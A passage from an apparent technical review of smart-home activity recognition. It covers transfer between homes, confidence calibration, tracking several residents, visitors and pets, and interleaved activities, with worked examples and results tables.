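Identical sensor events from two homes can have different labels if the annotators named activities differently. A recognizer that learned in Aruba to label dishwashing "Work" would be marked wrong in Milan, even if it detected the dishwashing correctly. Part of the measured drop in performance may therefore come from disagreement between annotators, which better sensors would not remove.

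### One kitchen sensor in two homes

A naive Bayes recognizer with one sensor and two activities shows how these changes affect a prediction. The numbers are invented. In home A, the resident cooks in 30 percent of windows and relaxes in the other 70 percent. The kitchen motion sensor fires in 90 percent of cooking windows and 5 percent of relaxing windows. When it fires, the probability of cooking is

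P(cooking | kitchen motion) = (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.305 ≈ 0.885.

Home B is open-plan, and its kitchen sensor also picks up movement around the sofa, so it fires in 60 percent of relaxing windows. If the resident still cooks in 30 percent of windows, the true probability of cooking when the sensor fires is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42) ≈ 0.39. If the resident cooks in only 10 percent, it is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54) ≈ 0.14. The recognizer still outputs 0.885 in both cases, because all its stored probabilities come from home A.

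The next table separates the effect of the floor plan from that of the resident's habits, assuming the recognizer labels every window of sensor data with kitchen motion "cooking" and every other window "relaxing".

| Kitchen | Windows spent cooking | True probability of cooking, given motion | Reported probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (home A) | 30% | 0.885 | 0.885 | 93.5% |
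| Closed | 10% | 0.67 | 0.885 | 94.5% |
| Open-plan (home B) | 30% | 0.39 | 0.885 | 55% |
| Open-plan (home B) | 10% | 0.14 | 0.885 | 45% |

With a closed kitchen, accuracy rises slightly when the resident rarely cooks, because relaxing is easier to recognize than cooking. But a third of the "cooking" labels are now wrong. The open-plan kitchen causes many more errors, and in the last row the recognizer is far less accurate than a program that always outputs "relaxing", which would be right 90 percent of the time.

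Suppose the installer corrects for label shift by setting the recognizer's base rate for cooking to 10 percent of windows, to match the new resident. The probability it reports then falls to 0.67, still far above the true 0.14, because the recognizer still uses a low rate of sensor firings while someone relaxes, which is wrong for the new floor plan.

### Which change costs most

The floor plan hurts recognition the most in this example only because of the numbers chosen. To measure each cause's effect in real homes, researchers would have to change one cause at a time, and the available studies only partly do this.

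Sensor names have the clearest effect. Thukral and colleagues replaced each name with a short sentence stating the sensor's type, room and value. Accuracy rose from 50.5 to 67.6 percent when training in Aruba and testing in Milan, and from 37.4 to 63.8 percent in the other direction. With training and testing in the same home, the method scored 90.5 percent in Milan and 92.8 percent in Aruba. On these figures, the names account for a little under half of the accuracy lost between homes.

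That share is uncertain because the change also replaced DeepCASAS's arbitrary integers with the output of a pretrained language model, which may help in other ways. The sentences lowered accuracy in four of the twelve pairs of homes. Cook's 2010 test also suggests that names are only part of the problem, since accuracy was still low with the sensors renamed by room.

Liu and colleagues came closer to isolating one factor, the accuracy of the floor plan. Their recognizer, LastAct, draws sensor events on a 32-by-32-pixel map of the home. They trained it on the correct map, then randomly shifted the sensors' positions on the map during testing. The home, resident, events and labels stayed the same. In the most severe test, the shifts had a standard deviation of about 1.7 pixels in each direction, or 5 percent of the map's width.

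| Home | Fall in macro F1, pure windows | Fall in macro F1, mixed windows |
|---|---|---|
| Milan | 0.7 points | 7.4 points |
| Aruba | 0.2 points | 6.3 points |
| Kyoto7 | 4.1 points | 3.7 points |
| Orange4Home | 12.2 points | 14.3 points |

LastAct therefore tolerates small errors in the map when a window contains one activity, at least in Milan and Aruba. But the sensors in the homes stayed in place, so the test measures the effect of an inaccurate map, not of a different floor plan. Liu and colleagues recommend updating the map and recalibrating or retraining the model if sensors move to other rooms.

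Researchers can also study the number of sensors separately by removing some from a recording, which keeps the home and resident the same. *Sensor Selection to Support Practical Use of Health-Monitoring Smart Environments* (Cook and Holder, 2011) addresses how many sensors a home needs and where to put them. The PlaceLab results showed that having fewer sensors is not always harmful. But Logan and colleagues trained a new classifier for each set of sensors, whereas a recognizer moved to a new home may lose sensors it already depends on.

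Rashidi and Cook studied a change of resident using data from a single smart apartment, and developed a method for transferring learned activities from one resident to another. Using one apartment kept the building constant, but their aim was to make the transfer work, not to compare the effect of a new resident with that of a new floor plan.

The 18 apartments that Feuz and Cook used were also in the same facility and shared two types of sensor and a list of 37 activities. Feuz and Cook trained a naive Bayes classifier in one apartment, matched the sensors by room, and tested it in another. Averaged over all 306 pairs, it did worse than a classifier trained on the target apartment's own data. Differences in sensor names or activity lists can't easily explain that gap. The cause could be the layout, the number of sensors or the resident, all of which changed together.

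The loss also depends heavily on which two homes are involved. Feuz and Cook tested automatic mapping methods that used one day of labels from the target apartment. On average, these methods also did worse than the classifier trained in the target apartment, but with the best source apartment for each target, they matched or beat it. This shows that some pairs of homes are similar enough to avoid most of the loss, though an installer wouldn't know in advance which source is best.

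No study appears to have established which factor reduces recognition accuracy most. A direct comparison would need the same person to live in two differently arranged apartments, and two people to take turns living in one of them, with the same sensors and annotator throughout.

### Confidence in an unfamiliar home

A recognizer can stay confident when its accuracy falls, which makes its errors more dangerous. A classifier is *calibrated* when its reported probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80 percent of the labels it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The invented recognizer is perfectly calibrated in home A, where its average confidence and its accuracy are both 93.5 percent. In home B, with a resident who rarely cooks, its accuracy is only 45 percent, but its average confidence is still 91 percent. A care system that acted on any label with a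 confidence above 0.8 would act on every "cooking" label, and six out of seven of those would be wrong.

How often this happens is unknown. The cross-home studies discussed here report accuracy or F1 but not calibration, and no one seems to have published a measurement for ambient sensors in an unfamiliar home. The available evidence comes from image recognition, phones and wearable sensors.

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection in images, reports that a detector can become overconfident or underconfident on unfamiliar data, and that these errors can differ between classes. Calibration can get worse even when an adaptation method has aligned the features of the old and new data, so higher accuracy in a new home would not guarantee reliable confidence. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that adaptation research usually focuses on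 accuracy, although overconfidence in the new setting is an equally important problem.

Adjusting confidence with data from the source home may not help. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) measures expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for twelve transfers between collections of images in different styles. The error averages 8.7 percent without adjustment and 10.5 percent after calibration on source images alone, which makes it worse in nine of the twelve transfers, though sometimes only slightly. Calibration on labeled target images lowers the average to 3.9 percent, but a newly equipped home has no labeled data.

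*DAPPER* (2021), a paper on mobile sensing, describes a similar problem with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. This raises or lowers the confidence of all the network's predictions. In a preliminary experiment on adapted models, leaving the scores unchanged gave the best average correlation between confidence and accuracy.

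A separate measure of uncertainty may be a better warning signal than the classifier's own probabilities. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* (2025) compares several such measures for activity recognition with worn devices. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much its outputs vary. It works best for an unseen person but performs poorly on an unseen dataset, where devices and sensor positions also differ. For an unseen dataset, the best method measures how far new data lie from the training data in the network's internal representation. A new home resembles an unseen dataset more than an unseen person, so distance is probably the better signal, although nobody appears to have tested this with ambient sensors.

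Distance would not help with the kitchen sensor, because a single window with kitchen motion looks the same in both homes. Only the overall rate differs. The sensor fires in 30.5 percent of windows in home A and 63 percent in home B with the resident who rarely cooks. That difference is visible without labels but has more than one possible explanation. A closed kitchen like home A's would also produce 63 percent if its resident cooked in 68 percent of windows, and 97 percent of the recognizer's "cooking" labels would then be correct.

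## Several residents, visitors and pets in one sensor stream

A kitchen sensor can fire unusually often because two people use the kitchen. When several people are at home, their events arrive in one stream, sorted only by time. A recognizer built for a single resident treats that stream as one person's behavior.

### Fourteen seconds in a shared apartment

Wang and Cook, in *Towards Unsupervised Multi-Resident Tracking in Ambient Assisted Living*, print part of the log from a two-bedroom CASAS apartment with 25 motion sensors. Two older adults live there, one of whom has Parkinson's disease, and their son and a friend sometimes visit and stay the night. An annotator used the log and a moving map of the apartment to work out who had triggered each event. These are all the ON events from 15:24:08 to 15:24:22 on 25 December 2016:

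| Time | Sensor | Triggered by |
|---|---|---|
| 15:24:08 | Kitchen dining chair | R2 |
| 15:24:08 | Kitchen, wide view | R2 |
| 15:24:09 | Dining room, wide view | R2 |
| 15:24:12 | Kitchen dining chair | R2 |
| 15:24:12 | Main entryway | R1 |
| 15:24:13 | Kitchen, wide view | R2 |
| 15:24:13 | Living room, wide view | R1 and R2 |
| 15:24:22 | Living room, wide view | R1 and R2 |

The last column shows that R1 was in the entryway while R2 was still in the kitchen. Without that column, the events could come from one person who gets up from the kitchen table, passes the front door and goes into the living room. A third person, R3, doesn't appear at all. R3 was last detected when a living room chair sensor switched off at 15:24:06, and a person who sits still triggers no motion sensor.

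The usual feature vector makes the confusion worse because it discards the order of events. A lone resident walking from the table to the living room could produce the same vector.

The chair and entryway sensors fired in the same second, which suggests two people but doesn't prove it, because R2 triggered both the kitchen and dining room sensors within a second of each other.

### How many ways to assign the events

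Researchers call the task of deciding who caused each event *data association*. Chen and colleagues (2026) define it as a mapping from each event to a set of residents. Suppose Alice opens the bedroom door, Bob gets up from a chair, and they then open the front door together. The correct sets are {Alice}, {Bob} and {Alice, Bob}. The set is empty if nobody caused the event, for instance when changing daylight triggers a light sensor.

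If each event has exactly one cause, *K* residents and *n* events allow

K × K × … × K = Kⁿ

assignments. Two people and twenty events give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. If the two can also cause an event together, each event has three possible answers, and the total rises to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Even the eight events in the table allow 7⁸ ≈ 5.8 million assignments among three people, since three people can form seven different non-empty groups. Most of these assignments would require somebody to jump between distant rooms, but a program has to rule them out without checking them one by one.

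Wang and Cook also distinguish tracking from identification, both of which a health monitor needs. Tracking separates the stream into "person 1" and "person 2", and identification determines which one is the resident with Parkinson's disease.

### One event at a time

In 2008, Crandall and Cook treated data association as ordinary classification. They trained a naive Bayes classifier on events labeled with residents' names, then used it to assign each new event to the most likely resident. This works to the extent that residents' habits differ, for example if only one resident uses the office chair. According to Wang and Cook, the experiments showed that a classifier can learn such differences.

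Naive Bayes ignores earlier events, so it can assign a bedroom event to one resident and then a living room event to the same resident a second later. The trained model also applies only to the people it was trained on, so a different couple would need a new set of labels, even in the same apartment.

### Residents who trigger nothing

A hidden Markov model carries information from one event to the next, but only the information in its hidden state. According to Chen and colleagues, the state in the models that Crandall, Singla and their colleagues built describes only the person who caused the current event. While Alice sleeps and Bob cooks, Bob causes every event, and the state doesn't include Alice's location. When the bedroom sensor then fires, the state gives no reason to attribute the event to Alice rather than Bob.

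*Exploring Entropy Measurements to Identify Multi-Occupancy in Activities of Daily Living* describes a design that uses one hidden Markov model to identify the resident and another to identify the activity. Performance was low, which the paper attributes to sensors that cannot identify who activated them.

Hsu and colleagues used conditional random fields to recognize activities and to work out who caused each sensor event, a step called data association. Solving either problem makes the other easier, so their program alternates between them, using its latest answer to one to improve the other. *A Two-stage Method for Solving Multi-resident Activity Recognition in Smart Environments* reports that good data association greatly improved activity recognition in their experiments. It also describes work by Chiang and Hsu, who raised accuracy further by modeling how residents interact, although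 their method assumed the data association was already known.

To track everyone, a model needs a state that covers the whole household, and the number of possible states grows quickly with each person. If each person can be at any of 25 sensors, two people have 625 possible combinations of positions and three have 15,625, without counting their activities.

### Keeping several guesses alive

Wilson and Atkeson proposed a way to handle this in 2005. Their model describes the household at time *t* as

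Sₜ = {sₜ¹, sₜ², …, sₜᴷ},

where each *s* is one resident's location and activity. Each resident has a separate hidden Markov model, which can learn from simpler, single-resident data. A particle filter then handles the question of who caused what.

A particle is one guess at the whole history of assignments so far. When an event arrives, each particle assigns it to somebody and updates that person's location. The filter then weights each particle by how well it explains the event, drops those with low weights and copies those with high ones.

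In an example with invented numbers, Alice is in the bedroom and Bob is in the kitchen when the living room sensor fires. Of 100 particles, 75 assign the event to Alice and 25 to Bob. A second later, the bedroom sensor fires. If Alice had moved to the living room, she would have had to go straight back, which has a probability of 0.05. If Bob had moved there, Alice would only have had to stir in the bedroom, which has a probability of 0.6. The combined weights are 75 × 0.05 = 3.75 for Alice and 25 × 0.6 = 15 for Bob, so the second event raises the share of the weight that assigns the first event to Bob from 25 to 80 percent.

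Wang and Cook point out that the method requires labeled activities and a fixed, known number of residents, so it cannot handle a guest. The number of particles it needs also becomes impractical as residents and events increase.

### Tracking people without labels

Wang and Cook's own method, sMRT, needs no labels, floor plan or list of residents. It begins by learning a map from the stream itself. Each sensor *i* receives a vector zᵢ, and training adjusts the vectors so that sensors which often fire close together in the stream end up close together in the space. The probability that sensor *j* is adjacent to sensor *i* is

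P(j | i) = exp(zᵢ · zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ · zₖ).

Training counts pairs of sensors that fire within several events of each other, not only consecutive ones, because another resident may trigger a sensor between two events from one person's walk.

sMRT then treats each resident as a point moving through this space at a roughly constant speed. It represents the household as a sum of bell-shaped curves whose weights add up to the expected number of people. At each step the filter predicts where the curves will move and corrects them using the sensors that are active. If the weights of one track add up to about two, as they may when a couple comes home together, sMRT splits it into two tracks.

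Wang and Cook compared sMRT with two other trackers, NN-SG and GNN-SG, on nine days of data from the apartment described above. NN-SG and GNN-SG both use a graph of adjacent sensors, drawn from the floor plan and weighted with labeled data. NN-SG assigns each event to the person most likely to have come from an adjacent sensor, and starts a new track if there is no such person. GNN-SG searches for the best overall match between all active sensors and all current tracks.

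| | sMRT | NN-SG | GNN-SG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a floor plan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Average error in number of active people | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.27 |
| Separate tracks over nine days | 2,834 | 569 | 1,441 |
| Tracking score (MRTA) | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. R1 alone accounts for 63 percent of the annotated links between events and people. Wang and Cook also match each track, after tracking is done, to the resident who caused most of its events according to the annotator's labels. A tracker that repeatedly loses people and starts new tracks therefore loses little accuracy, because this matching reconnects the fragments. sMRT produced more than 300 tracks a day for a household that never included more than four people.

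Wang and Cook introduced the tracking score for this reason. It is 1 minus the ratio of errors to true links, and the errors include missed residents, extra tracks and changes of identity. On this measure, sMRT scores well below NN-SG. Wang's *Unsupervised Multi-resident Tracking in Smart Environments* describes an additional step that reduces changes of identity, and reports tests in two shared homes.

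GAMUT, a related method from *Multi-Person Activity Recognition in Continuously Monitored Smart Homes* (2021), also estimates the number of residents and separates their events without labels, then identifies each person's activities. Chen and colleagues argue that both methods model movement poorly because they treat a resident as a point drifting at constant speed, whereas people move between rooms for reasons. While a resident triggers no sensors, the filter's uncertainty about their position keeps growing until the filter drops the track and later treats the same resident as a newcomer.

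### From translation to a sequence of decisions

Two earlier systems by Chen's group avoid this imaginary space. Seq2Res takes a block of mixed events and outputs a separate sequence for each resident. It keeps no memory between blocks, so it can lose track of a resident who triggers no sensors for a long time. LAHAR uses GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, to keep a written summary of what each resident was last doing and to infer who could have caused the next event. This is slow and expensive, and it makes little use of sensor data recorded in the home.

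Chen and colleagues (2026) treat data association as a Markov decision process, a standard model for choices made one after another. The state is the current event plus the events already assigned to each resident. An action assigns the current event to one or more people. The state then updates to include that assignment and the next event. The reward is 1 if the action assigns the event to exactly the right people and 0 otherwise.

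They train the system by behavior cloning, which means it learns to imitate correct decisions, here the annotators' labels. One version, BC, is a small transformer, a neural network that weighs all the events in the history against one another. The other, LLM+BC, is a fine-tuned language model with four billion parameters that also receives a description of the rooms and sensors.

Assigning an event to a resident can look right until later events contradict it. In one CASAS session, the first event came from a sensor that two people often trigger together. BC gave probabilities of 0.865 for A and 0.507 for B. Because it treats the two as independent, it calculated 0.865 × 0.507 ≈ 0.438 for "both" and 0.865 × 0.493 ≈ 0.426 for "A alone". It wrongly chose "both" for this event and the next three. When B then triggered a distant sensor, BC had already placed both residents elsewhere, and it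 assigned the event to A. Beam search, which keeps several candidate histories and picks the best at the end, assigned all five events correctly.

### What the scores measure

Chen and colleagues tested on the CASAS two-resident sessions, MARBLE and MuRAL, holding out a fifth of the sessions in each. The table gives accuracy in percent, and BC chooses one event at a time. "One person" is a program that assigns every event to the same resident.

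| Method | CASAS | MARBLE | MuRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 58.0 | 72.9 | 55.1 |
| sMRT | 56.1 | 11.9 | 52.9 |
| LAHAR | – | 73.0 | 61.6 |
| BC | 75.7 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| LLM+BC | – | 82.4 | 77.3 |

The new methods clearly beat the others, but the trivial program, which assigns everything to one resident, is a strong baseline. On MARBLE, where many sessions involve only one person, LAHAR does no better than this baseline, and LLM+BC beats it by less than ten points. sMRT does worst there, partly because it was designed for long streams from motion sensors, while MARBLE has no motion sensors and its sessions average 26 events.

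These figures also measure consistency only over short stretches. Chen and colleagues slide a 16-event window along each session and name the people in each window by order of appearance. A system that swapped Alice and Bob an hour ago and has kept them swapped would still score 100 percent in the current window. Longer windows expose more of these swaps. On MuRAL, BC's accuracy falls from 90.8 percent in very short windows to 45.7 percent in windows of 128 events.

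In one MuRAL session, LLM+BC swapped two residents for 17 events in a row, over more than three minutes. The swap began after resident A came home, put a bag on the couch and went to the bathroom. The couch sensor has a delay, so it switched off only one second before the bathroom sensor came on. LLM+BC assigned the bathroom event to resident B, probably because nobody could cover that distance in a second. Its reasoning about walking times was sound, but it had no information about the sensor's delay.

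### Activities that people share

Two people sometimes trigger the same sensor event, as when a couple walks from the kitchen to the dining room together. Such shared events make up 14.4 percent of the events in the CASAS sessions and 8.5 percent in MuRAL. Most trackers can assign each event to only one person. Chen and colleagues believe theirs is the first that can assign an event to several. The BC version assigned the right number of people to 35 percent of shared events in CASAS, and both versions of the tracker did so for about 41 percent in MuRAL. In nearly all the other cases, they assigned too few.

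Recognizers struggle to count the people in a home largely because a motion sensor sends the same ON message for one person as for two. They have to infer the number from later events. If sensors in two different rooms fire just after the front door opens, two people probably came in, but if both people sit down on the same couch, the stream may never contain evidence of the second person.

Shared activities also make it unclear whose activity a label describes. In one CASAS task, Resident 1 briefly helps Resident 2. A tracker that misses the handover may record no help, or attribute most of the task to Resident 1.

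### Moving the tracker to another apartment

Chen and colleagues also trained LLM+BC on one dataset and tested it on the other, changing only the written description of the home. Accuracy is again in percent:

| Training data | Tested on MARBLE | Tested on MuRAL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | 46.0 |
| MARBLE | 82.4 | 69.5 |
| MuRAL | 76.5 | 77.3 |

The model trained on MARBLE scores 8 points lower on MuRAL than a model trained there, but still 14 points higher than the one-person program. DeepCASAS drops far more between homes. One likely reason for the difference is that data association depends heavily on who could physically have reached a sensor, and the written floor plan supplies much of that information for any apartment.

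The model trained on MuRAL scores 76.5 percent on MARBLE, but this result is weaker than it appears. The model had mostly stopped separating people, which lowers accuracy on MARBLE only slightly, and its estimates of the number of people are nearly as poor as those of the one-person program.

The descriptions matter even when the home stays the same. When Chen and colleagues removed the floor plan and sensor descriptions and retrained the model, accuracy fell to 78.9 percent on MARBLE and 75.6 percent on MuRAL, close to BC's level. They did not try the full version on CASAS because they found its many ceiling motion sensors hard to describe in words. Most homes in the benchmark recordings rely on that kind of sensor.

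The researchers describe the method as a technical foundation that is not ready for deployment. Both apartments in the transfer test had sensors placed to isolate individuals, including eight pressure mats on MARBLE's seats, which few households would install. Training also requires somebody to label every event with the name of the person who caused it, which the researchers consider impractical in everyday homes. They also say that the method's robustness to sparse sensors and outdated floor plans is unresolved.

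### Whose cooking time is it?

A health service may care more about totals, such as how long each person spends cooking, than about single events. Chen and colleagues estimated these durations for eight CASAS test sessions. They gave their system the correct activity labels, so all the errors came from assigning events to the wrong person.

Estimated total durations were mostly within 7 percent of the truth for activities early in a session, but much less accurate for later ones. Estimates for Resident 2's last activities were 37 to 38 percent too short, and one of Resident 1's was 157 percent too long. sMRT's errors were larger than these for 15 of the 16 combinations of resident and activity.

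These percentages are totals over all eight sessions, so overestimates in one session can cancel underestimates in another. In two sessions, BC merged the two residents into one, so it recorded zero seconds for an activity that Resident 2 had done for more than five minutes during dinner preparation. In another, it swapped the residents and credited Resident 1 with 273 seconds of an activity that only Resident 2 had done. A clinician comparing the two residents' records would see one person doing more than usual and the other doing nothing.

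Chen and colleagues justify assuming perfect labels by citing a study of single-resident CASAS homes that reported over 98 percent accuracy. In an unfamiliar home, a recognizer may be right only half the time, and its errors about the activity would add to the errors about who was doing it.

### Why health studies leave out shared homes

Chen and colleagues describe three studies of functional or cognitive decline that left out shared homes. Aramendi and colleagues, who predicted functional decline from activity labels, discarded all data from two-resident homes because they couldn't reliably separate the residents' activities. Giannios and colleagues, who looked for signs of mild cognitive impairment in how people prepare meals, limited their method to people living alone. Riboni and colleagues, who looked for early signs of cognitive decline, left shared homes to future work.

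A review by Chan and colleagues suggests that these cases are typical. It covered 46 studies of health monitoring at home, and only a small minority reported how accurately they detected more than one person. None of the clinical studies with ambient sensors had specifically validated its system in realistic shared homes. The evidence for this kind of monitoring therefore comes almost entirely from people who live alone, and is of little use in judging how well the monitoring would work for a couple.

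Some researchers have tried to tell residents apart by walking speed instead. *Pervasive Computing Technologies to Continuously Assess Alzheimer’s Disease Progression and Intervention Efficacy* describes an experiment at ORCATECH, a research center on aging and technology. Motion sensors along a route through the home measure walking speed, and the speeds of two residents form two overlapping bell curves. An occasional walking test in a clinic shows which curve belongs to whom. The method worked when the residents' clinical walking speeds differed by at least 15 centimeters per second, but many couples probably don't differ that much. A health monitor would also track walking speed for signs of change, and a resident who slows down may be mistaken for the other.

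A device worn on the body avoids the problem, so *MICAR*, a system for homes with several inhabitants, combines ambient sensors with wearables. But people then have to wear the device at home every day, and Chan and colleagues found evidence that residents accept ambient sensors more readily than wearables.

### Visitors

Sensors in the home of someone who lives alone also record visiting friends, relatives and carers. The people who most need monitoring may have the most carers. If the son in Wang and Cook's apartment stays the night, a program that counts night-time bathroom visits will count his too.

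The simplest way to detect a visit is to look for unusually many events. *An Entropy-Based Approach for Anomaly Detection in Activities of Daily Living* describes two methods that do this with a Poisson process, which models how many events occur in a given time at a certain average rate. A hidden on/off variable raises the rate during a visit. The more complex method lets the normal rate vary over the day and week and models several sensors separately.

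The Poisson model can mistake a busy resident for a visitor because motion events come in bursts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a resident normally triggers 20 events in an afternoon hour and the home records 45. Under the model, the chance of at least 45 events without a visitor is about one in a million, but a resident cleaning the house could easily trigger that many. The more elaborate method had a total precision of only 64 percent. If that term has its usual meaning, more than a third of the visits it reported did not happen. The simpler method was tested in only two apartments.

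Trackers could in principle detect visitors without a separate alarm, since a guest should appear as another track. In the MuRAL session with the swapped residents, LLM+BC recognized a third person who came in through the front door and assigned all of that person's events correctly. In Wang and Cook's apartment, all three trackers reached F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.80 for R3, who was probably a visitor. sMRT and NN-SG completely missed R4, who had only 11 events in nine days.

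However, a new track is weak evidence of a new person. NN-SG drops a resident whom no sensor has detected for 50 events, which Wang and Cook equate to about 100 seconds on average. Someone who sits down to read a newspaper can therefore be dropped, then tracked as a new person when they get up.

### Pets

There is little evidence on how pets affect activity recognition. Wang and Cook warn that an animal can turn a single-resident home into one with several occupants, and *Multioccupant activity recognition in pervasive smart home environments* (Benmansour, Bouchachia and Feham, 2016) includes pets in its definition of the problem. Neither measures the effect. The Milan and Cairo homes each had a pet, but their data were annotated for human activities, so it is impossible to tell from the scores how many motion events the animal triggered or how many errors it caused.

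The kitchen sensor example gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose the resident of home A gets a cat that triggers the sensor in a fifth of all windows, whatever the resident is doing. The sensor now fires in 92 percent of cooking windows instead of 90, and in 24 percent of relaxing windows instead of 5. When it fires, the true probability of cooking falls from 0.885 to

(0.30 × 0.92) / (0.30 × 0.92 + 0.70 × 0.24) ≈ 0.62.

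A recognizer trained before the cat arrived would still report the old figure.

Chen and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of pets when they inserted false events from randomly chosen sensors into the CASAS sessions. Adding 1 percent noise hardly affected BC's accuracy, but 5 percent lowered it from 75.7 to 70.1 percent, and 10 percent lowered it to 58.1 percent, the level of the one-person program. At 10 percent, BC filtered out half of the false events but also 11 percent of the real ones. A pet may well be harder to filter out than random noise, because it walks from room to room and leaves a path that looks like a person's.

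Burglar alarms often use "pet-immune" motion detectors, mounted on a wall and angled or masked to miss small animals near the floor. This doesn't work for the narrow-field ceiling sensors in many CASAS homes, because they point straight down at the floor. Contact sensors on cupboards and the fridge are more reliable signs of a person, since few animals open them.

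## Interleaved and concurrent activities

A person who lives alone, without visitors or pets, can still cause recognition errors by starting one activity before finishing another. Somebody who puts the kettle on, answers the phone and then comes back to make the tea has *interleaved* two activities. Somebody who stirs a pot while talking on the phone is doing two activities *concurrently*. Data association doesn't help, because the same person causes every event. The recognizer has to assign each event to an activity, and some events belong to two.

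### Kettle, phone, kettle

Here is an invented log of the interrupted tea:

| Time | Event | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 08:10:00 | Kettle switched on | Making tea |
| 08:11:30 | Phone lifted | Phone call |
| 08:14:30 | Phone put down | Phone call |
| 08:14:40 | Kettle lifted | Making tea |

A hidden Markov model allows only one activity at a time. Suppose it continues the current activity with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Suppose also that a phone event has probability 0.8 during a call and 0.05 while the resident makes tea. The kettle events contribute the same factor to both explanations below, so the products don't include them.

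If the phone's sensor reports only the lift, the scores are:

- tea, phone, tea: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.008
- tea throughout: 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 0.041

The model absorbs the call into the tea-making. If the sensor also reports when the resident puts the phone down, the result changes:

- tea, phone, phone, tea: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0058
- tea throughout: 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0018

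Now every event gets the correct label, but the phone call splits the tea-making into two segments. A program that counts unbroken runs of a label would record two cups of tea, and a health service that counts meals this way would count an interrupted dinner twice. The model also doesn't track how far the tea-making had progressed. After the call its hidden state is "tea", so it gives switching the kettle on again no lower a probability than at the start. A dementia service would want to know whether the person continued making the tea or started over.

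Windows cause a different problem when the resident switches tasks inside one. A 30-event window might contain 10 events from making tea, 12 from a phone call and 8 more from making tea. Most of its events are from making tea, and so is the last one. If the window had started and ended eight events earlier, and the eight events added at its start were also from making tea, it would still contain 18 tea events and 12 phone events, but it would end during the call. A recognizer that only counts how often each sensor fired could receive the same numbers for both windows. Aminikhanghahi and Cook, in *Enhancing Activity Recognition using CPD-based Activity Segmentation*, note that a window's label can refer to the whole window or to its beginning, middle or end. These conventions give different labels for such windows, and none of them describes everything the resident did.

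Windows that mix activities are common in real recordings. Liu, You and colleagues (2025), in *MARAuder's Map*, cut the Milan stream into 60-event windows, moving forward six events at a time, and found between one and five different labels per window. The mixing was worst for going from bed to the toilet, leaving home and taking evening medication, which are all brief. Counting different labels understates how often people switch activities. In one of the paper's examples, a resident stops reading to check the laundry, then goes back to the book, which gives two labels but three stretches of activity.

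### Storing where each activity stopped

One remedy is to keep track of where the person left off in each activity. Modayil, Bai and Kautz (2008) did this in *Improving the Recognition of Interleaved Activities* with an interleaved hidden Markov model, which extends the hidden Markov model so that its state holds both the current activity and the last object the person used in each activity.

The first test of the interleaved model used simulated data in which a person makes a stir-fry and then a jello dessert. The person stirs each for five minutes with the same spoon, stopping every minute for a drink of water. When the person picks up the spoon again after a drink, an ordinary hidden Markov model can only guess which dish the spoon is for, because its state contains nothing from before the drink. The interleaved model's state still records which activity last used the spoon. The ordinary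 model was 66 percent accurate, and the interleaved model was 100 percent accurate.

If *a* is the current activity and *l* is the list of last-used objects, the probability of moving to activity *a′* and list *l′* is

P(a′, l′ | a, l) = P(a′ | a) × P(l′[a′] | l[a′], a′).

The first factor is the chance of switching from one activity to the other. The second is the chance of using the next object, given the last object used in the resumed activity, however long ago that was. The entries for all other activities must stay unchanged. In the tea example, the entry for tea is still "kettle switched on" when the call ends, so the model can predict that the resident will lift the kettle next.

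Modayil and colleagues used recordings of 11 interleaved morning activities with 43 kinds of object, which allow 11 × 43¹¹, or about 10¹⁹, states. Their program therefore keeps only 11 lists, the most likely one for each possible current activity. This was accurate enough in practice. When the person returned to an activity, its stored entry was correct 87 percent of the time.

The recordings covered ten days and more than 23,000 object readings, and the person switched activities every 74 seconds on average.

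| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Label each object on its own | 13.4% |
| Ordinary hidden Markov model | 4.5% |
| Interleaved model, using the whole recording | 1.2% |
| Interleaved model, using only events so far | 2.9% |

A live system couldn't use the best-performing version, which corrects earlier labels using later events, and would have to use the version with a 2.9 percent error rate. The ordinary model's 4.5 percent error rate also relied on later events, so the table doesn't show how much the bookmarks would improve on an ordinary model running live.

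These error rates are very low partly because the sensors were informative. The person wore a radio-frequency tag reader on the wrist, which identified each tagged object near the hand. A ceiling motion sensor can't distinguish a kettle from a saucepan on the same counter, so a list of last-used motion sensors would hold much less information. Modayil and colleagues suggest applying their model to other kinds of sensor, but they tested it only on tag readings.

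### Linking distant events and allowing several labels

A skip-chain conditional random field deals with interruptions by linking events on either side of them. The ordinary version described earlier connects each label only to the one just before it. The skip-chain version adds connections between selected events further apart:

p(y | X) = (1 / Z(X)) × ∏ₜ ψ(yₜ, yₜ₋₁, xₜ) × ∏₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎ φ(yᵤ, yᵥ, xᵤ, xᵥ).

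The first product covers neighboring events, and the second covers the linked pairs *u* and *v*. A link between the two kettle events could make the whole sequence more probable if both are labeled "tea". Strong evidence about one then helps label the other, despite the call in between. The designer or the training procedure has to choose the links well, since two kettle events three hours apart probably belong to different cups of tea. The extra links also form loops in the network of labels, which generally makes exact calculation much harder.

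*CIGAR* (Hu and Yang, 2008) used this model for interleaved goals and added a separate step for concurrent ones. The program first estimates a probability for each goal, then adjusts these estimates with a graph of how the goals are related. Suppose the estimates are 0.8 for eating and 0.45 for watching television. If the graph shows that the two usually go together, the program can raise the estimate for television, and both goals can be active at once. Hu and Yang separated the steps because training one model for both interleaving and concurrency would be too complex. They report better accuracy on several real datasets from wireless and sensor networks.

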